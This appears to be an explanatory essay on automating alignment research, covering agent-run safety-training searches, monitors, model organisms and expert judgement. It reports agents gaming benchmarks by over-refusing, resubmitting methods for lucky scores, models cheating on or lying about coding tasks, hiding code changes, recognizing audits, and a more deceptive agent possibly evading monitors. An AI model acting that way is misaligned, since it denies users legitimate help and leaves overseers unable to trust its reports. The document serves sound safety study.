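A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave clearer results. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three scores the team had not optimized. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team.

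According to Chen and colleagues, one of those three scores was the share of harmless requests the model answered, so the average mixes safety with helpfulness. But two of the three scores fell for every team, so at least one of the other two jailbreak benchmarks always got worse.

Searching on a single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing too much. On HarmBench, methods that the evaluator rejected for excessive refusals had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for accepted methods. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. The most extreme model answered only 6% of harmless requests, far below the required 58%.

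### Whether higher scores meant safer models

The main audits covered only the methods that the researchers had selected. For two failures, they also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, with 100 conversations each:

| Position on the leaderboard | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
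| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audits, methods from the middle of the leaderboard produced much safer models than those from the bottom, but the top methods did little better than the middle ones. On deception, the winner scored slightly worse than the middle method, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The lowest-ranked deception method made the model less safe than before training, even though it had raised the model's scores on every benchmark used in the search.

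Chen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the levelling off. The benchmarks may stop providing useful signal once a method does fairly well on them. The small models may be close to the safest behaviour they can learn in 30 minutes of training, or the gains may continue too slowly for this test to detect. Range restriction among the leading methods could also produce the same pattern. Four methods per failure are too few to decide between these explanations.

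Another experiment shows how much benchmark and audit results can differ. The researchers ran new searches in which agents could train only methods that another model judged novel. On sycophancy, the best novel method closed 34% of the gap, against 23% for the ordinary search after a similar number of attempts. But the model it produced did worse in the Petri audits than the one from the ordinary search, and was only slightly safer than the original model. On power seeking, both searches closed 41% of the gap, but the novel method produced a much safer model according to the audits.

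As in architecture search, the benchmark scores were more useful for rejecting weak candidates than for picking the best one. Auditing several methods from the upper half of the leaderboard might therefore lead to a safer model than continuing to raise the benchmark score.

### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method outscored the best human idea, and their searches took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

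The agents had a large advantage, however, because they could see their scores and try again. The people only submitted written proposals, which the study's team implemented. The geometric mean especially penalizes such proposals, since an idea that helps on two benchmarks but not on the third scores zero. With one round of feedback, a researcher might have improved the result on the third. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

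The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upward. There were also far more agent ideas than human ones. If the two groups' ideas were equally good on average and varied equally, the best of 150 independent ideas would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.3 for the best of six. The number of ideas alone could therefore put the agents well ahead, though their methods were not independent, because each could build on earlier ones.

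Anthropic highlights a comparison on deception in which the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the final results of several searches, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals, including the weak ones. The best human proposal did much better than that average, and Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of it. Both methods use the same main idea of training the model to give its own honest answers under pressure.

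The agents' clearest advantage is cost. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost around $960, plus the GPUs. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results in 30 further searches, so these agents could find workable directions without that help. But all the agents had the same survey of published human research.

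### Using Petri as the score

In the main experiments, a method that fixed one failure could have made another worse without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues therefore ran searches to reduce ten failures together, using Petri scores instead of the benchmarks. Twelve agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 on Qwen2.5-72B, and all ten failures became less severe in both models.

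Refusing more requests was again the easiest way to raise the score. On GLM-4-32B, the best accepted model had an overall score of 21.6%, while one rejected for excessive refusals reached 48.0%. A model passed the refusal check if the confidence interval for its refusal rating overlapped a limit based on the original model. Both winners only just passed, with intervals that began exactly at the limit on GLM-4-32B and 0.001 below it on Qwen2.5-72B. As with instruction-following, the search led to most of the loss that the check allowed.

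In the most ambitious search, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best set had around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

The agent chose among its attempts using the same audit that produced the 65%, so that figure benefits from selection. A fresh audit might show a larger gap with the released model. The released model may also have some advantage on such audits, since Anthropic uses Petri to assess its Claude models.

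Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters more here than it does for small models. The evaluator rejected models that showed more signs of recognizing the audit, but a judge that reads only the conversation would miss a model that recognized the audit without saying so.

Anthropic calls the winning data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison covers only the ten failures in the audit, while production training also has to shape other behaviour. The early version had also already learned from some alignment data, so the result does not come from the 2,400 examples alone.

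The experiment is a limited test of whether a weaker AI can align a stronger one, because the two models were almost equally capable. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 156 on an index of general capability, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 158.

### Why transfer went better than in the earlier study

The methods from the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues generalized less reliably. Agents in that experiment worked on a single chat task, while the later study required progress on several benchmarks and kept another hidden. The single-benchmark experiments suggest that using several benchmarks helped, although the InjecAgent result shows that methods found through a narrow search can sometimes generalize too.

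The agents in the later study also had less opportunity to exploit luck or shortcuts. One monitor checked each method before training, and a second examined all 1,601 attempts afterwards and found cheating in 39, none of which became a reported result. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a more deceptive agent might get past the same monitors.

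Part of the difference comes from the tests, because beating an untrained model on another benchmark for the same failure is easier than improving Anthropic's production training. The ten failures also had many published remedies, which the agents mostly refined. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. The two studies also used different agents and problems, so comparing them cannot show how much each change in design contributed.

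The search on Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the hardest transfer problem because the agent worked directly on the model it was meant to improve. Wen and colleagues applied EM posterior to a production Claude model, but nobody has reported doing the same with the methods found on the small models.

The study has other limits. Its capability checks covered only knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so the methods may have damaged other abilities without the checks detecting it. Benchmarks and Petri audits are only proxies for how a model behaves with real users. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

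## Alignment research whose results cannot be checked in advance

Engineers trust an optimizer such as Muon because they have trained large models with it and measured the loss. Some alignment questions allow no such test before a model's release. The worry about automating research on these questions has three steps:

1. A good score on a proxy shows little about the target until someone measures the target.
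2. For some alignment questions, that measurement is missing or unreliable.
3. A poor proxy could therefore go unnoticed until a misaligned model was already in use.

The earlier cases support the first step. Lion's speedups, FunSearch's packing rules and the EM posterior method all looked better on their proxies than on harder targets, and only tests on those targets revealed the difference. A proof can replace such a test, as it does for matrix multiplication schemes, but researchers have no comparable proof for a language model's behaviour.

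### Where the measurement is missing

Rare failures are hard to measure because a test may never trigger them. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, n test conversations will include at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In 100,000 tests, the chance of seeing a failure at least once is 95% if it occurs once in 33,000 conversations, but only 1% if it occurs once in 10 million. A service that handled a billion conversations would still encounter the rarer failure about 100 times. Chen and colleagues add that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to justify one.

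Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of methods because each needed only about 30 minutes of training. If each trial took two days, a GPU could run only one in the time it now takes to run 96. Chen and colleagues expect progress on such failures to continue, but perhaps more slowly than on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

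When a model is more capable than its evaluators, they may not be able to tell good behaviour from bad even when they see it. Tests can also mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites earlier work in which models voiced this suspicion in 17–21% of simulated audits.

### How errors could pass review

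Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, make the most detailed case for the third step. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers judge whether the next is safe. The plan ends with an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. They assume that the research agents are not scheming, and argue that the plan could still fail through ordinary mistakes.

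The argument by Bowkis and colleagues depends on whether a task is crisp or fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks do not, though people can judge some of them reliably, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues count three parts of alignment research as hard to supervise in this way: deciding what a proxy result implies about the real target, combining evidence from many studies, and choosing which research directions to fund.

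An agent trained on human approval will tend to keep the mistakes that reviewers miss. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce more research than people have time to check, and some of it may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

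Even if every study is sound, researchers can combine the results incorrectly. Suppose a safe model would pass all ten tests in a set, a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each, and researchers initially consider the two equally likely. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a mistaken assumption that lets a scheming model pass every time, the probability is about 9%, and a hundred more tests built on the same assumption would barely lower it. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions.

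In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and relativity led physicists to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on finding mistakes later, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

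This is mainly an argument, with little direct evidence that serious errors already escape review. Bowkis and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Researchers know these rates because they caught the cheating and lying, so the figures show that agents produce misleading work but not that people fail to notice it.

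### The case for starting with measurable problems

Jan Leike of Anthropic is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. This AI would work at a human level, so people could still understand its research, and it could then work on aligning a superintelligent system.

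Leike's main evidence is that Anthropic's models did much better in automated audits over six months of 2025. Simple additions to the training data also reduced harmful behaviour in one set of agentic scenarios to almost zero, though this may not hold in other scenarios. Anthropic later published case studies of further agentic failures, in which models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a stand-in for a human.

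Leike also concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing much of its 2025 oversight research on them. One suggested workaround is to let agents try many ideas, filter the findings, and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. Repetition would expose lucky results, but not a flawed assumption shared by every run. One reader of the essay objected that every stage of research involves fuzzy judgements, even choosing which results to plot, so people cannot check them separately.

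The two sides agree about much of the work that agents do now. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues when they argue that measurable failures are comparatively safe to automate, because a fix can be tested on a benchmark instead of being judged by a fallible person. In the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith takes the related view that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, while some other kinds may be unusually hard to judge.

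Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that have no objective score. People would act as the weak teacher, and a strong model trained on their flawed judgements of research might learn to judge research better than they do. Wen and colleagues' agents had mixed results on code and in production, so the evidence for a general solution is still weak.

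### Testing a proxy on successive models

Researchers can check some proxies after each release and use what they learn on the next model. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict each model's failures from information about its predecessor. OpenAI has tested a simpler version.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) started with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies and an AI judge check those replies for 19 kinds of failure. They then compared the failure rates with estimates from real ChatGPT use.

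The predictions were off by an average factor of 3.6, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. That is imprecise, but the rates themselves ranged over four orders of magnitude. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its search tool as a calculator, and the old conversations revealed even this new behavior at about the rate seen in real use.

The proxy's errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, than for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. A proxy that worked well for chat could therefore become less reliable as people use models for longer tasks.

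This is good evidence against the strongest form of the third step, because the researchers found where their proxy was poor. But they needed data from real use to find it, and a failure that the judges missed in both settings would not have shown up as a prediction error. The approach works best for failures that are common enough to count and mild enough to discover after release.

Sheahan and Carroll also raise a question about what the audits behind Leike's optimism measure. They ranked models by how often a judge found any fault in their replies to ordinary WildChat messages. Across 11 models, this ranking correlated at 0.97 with Petri's, although Petri is designed to find serious misbehaviour such as deception. Both tests may reflect a general tendency toward safe behaviour, or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on everyday faults such as hallucination. In the second case, a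 better score would be weaker evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right.

### How well experts judge research proposals

When no measurement exists, human judgement can substitute for it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton studied how consistent that judgement is. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments and asked ten AI safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

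The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of the other pair of researchers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Combining discussion with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion passed the filter, so the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points.

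Agreement is a different measure from accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is really better and that two researchers each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 68% would mean that each researcher was right 80% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean 62%. Shared mistaken beliefs, however, can raise agreement while lowering accuracy.

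In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which more careful reading could fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Settling these disagreements would often require running the research.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 48% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. The other models' scores were within the margin of error of guessing.

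The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. These results cover models released up to about August 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Human judgement, like architecture proxies and safety benchmarks, separates very good candidates from very bad ones more reliably than it ranks similar ones. But here nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a model that matched the labels perfectly would have learned what these researchers prefer, including any mistakes they share.

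### Findings from deliberately misaligned models

Researchers also study alignment on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to misbehave. They know what is wrong with such a model, so they can check whether a detection method finds it. The method may still fail on a model that became misaligned by accident.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters how the misbehaviour is created. They used seven techniques to train 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters, and made 96 more by training models to imitate them. They then tried to uncover the hidden behaviour with four tools that examine a model's internal activity.

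The tools' success depended strongly on the training method, the behaviour, the original model and how the researchers generated the data. It varied widely even between models that showed the behaviour equally strongly. The hidden behaviour was often harder to find when the researchers mixed the harmful examples into a more realistic training process instead of adding them at the end. Success on standard model organisms may therefore make these tools look better than they are.

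The 2026 post *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing model organisms behave unrealistically, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's internal activity and written reasoning still look natural. These checks can reject a bad proxy, but they cannot show that the remaining proxies resemble a misaligned frontier model, because researchers have no confirmed example of such a model to compare them with.

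A finding can fail to carry over even between two versions of the same model. Training a model on a narrow kind of harmful data sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets developed similar internal patterns, and that removing these patterns reduced the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a test of this on a 32-billion-parameter model. In a version trained on bad medical advice, removing that version's own pattern reduced misalignment, but removing the pattern found after training on insecure code increased it.

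*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) found that models behaved better after training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and worse after training on stories about misaligned ones. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested whether this method carried over to a larger model, the size of o4-mini, and a more realistic training process. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training.

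On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most of the chat tests, the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same, and on one the misaligned copy did better. On the agentic tests, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

This result does not rule out the method, because OpenAI tried only one set of documents at one stage of training and left out the safety training that a released model would receive. But the choice of test matters, because the method would have seemed to work if judged only by questions close to the training documents, while the realistic tests showed little sign that it did.

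### Predicting results before running experiments

If alignment experiments take too long to run in large numbers, good forecasts of their results could help researchers choose which ones to run. Several groups have tested how well language models forecast results in ordinary machine learning, where the answers are easy to check.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 269 proposed changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, such as estimating taxi fares. They gave five models the original code, its score and the proposed change, and asked for the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting in 82% of cases whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the results (R² = 0.49).

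The selection formula implies that picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would yield, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea. The figure could be lower in practice, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, while a research agent chooses only among ideas meant to help. The correlation would probably be lower among those ideas because their effects span a narrower range. All five models also underestimated large changes, and the R² of Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 across tasks.

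Training on past results can improve forecasts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1% at predicting which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. Guessing would give 50%, so before training the model probably gave unusable answers as well as wrong ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) also studies such predictions as a way to choose which experiments to run on a limited budget.

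These forecasters had measured results to learn from or be tested against. Bowkis and colleagues consider an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then has to design a new experiment to test whether a model is honest. The skill might carry over, because both tasks require understanding what drives a model's behaviour. But nobody can score the new experiment directly, and if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will have learned to predict a bad measure.

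### Practice problems with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for tasks that are hard to supervise. One is to train them on easier tasks and learn to predict when the skill carries over. The other is scalable oversight, which helps people judge work they could not judge unaided, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Existing oversight methods usually break a question into simpler ones, but they have no good way to combine the answers when those answers are uncertain and share assumptions.

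To make progress on both, they recommend practising on problems that look hard to the judge but have a known answer. An expert can grade a task that a non-expert cannot, so researchers can measure how much a form of oversight helps the non-expert. Agents can also work from the records of a completed research project too recent to appear in their training data, and researchers can compare the agents' conclusions with what the project found.

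They also propose a direct test of whether errors escape review. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. The share of errors the second team missed would measure a risk that has so far mostly been argued about, at least for the kinds of errors the first team thought to plant.
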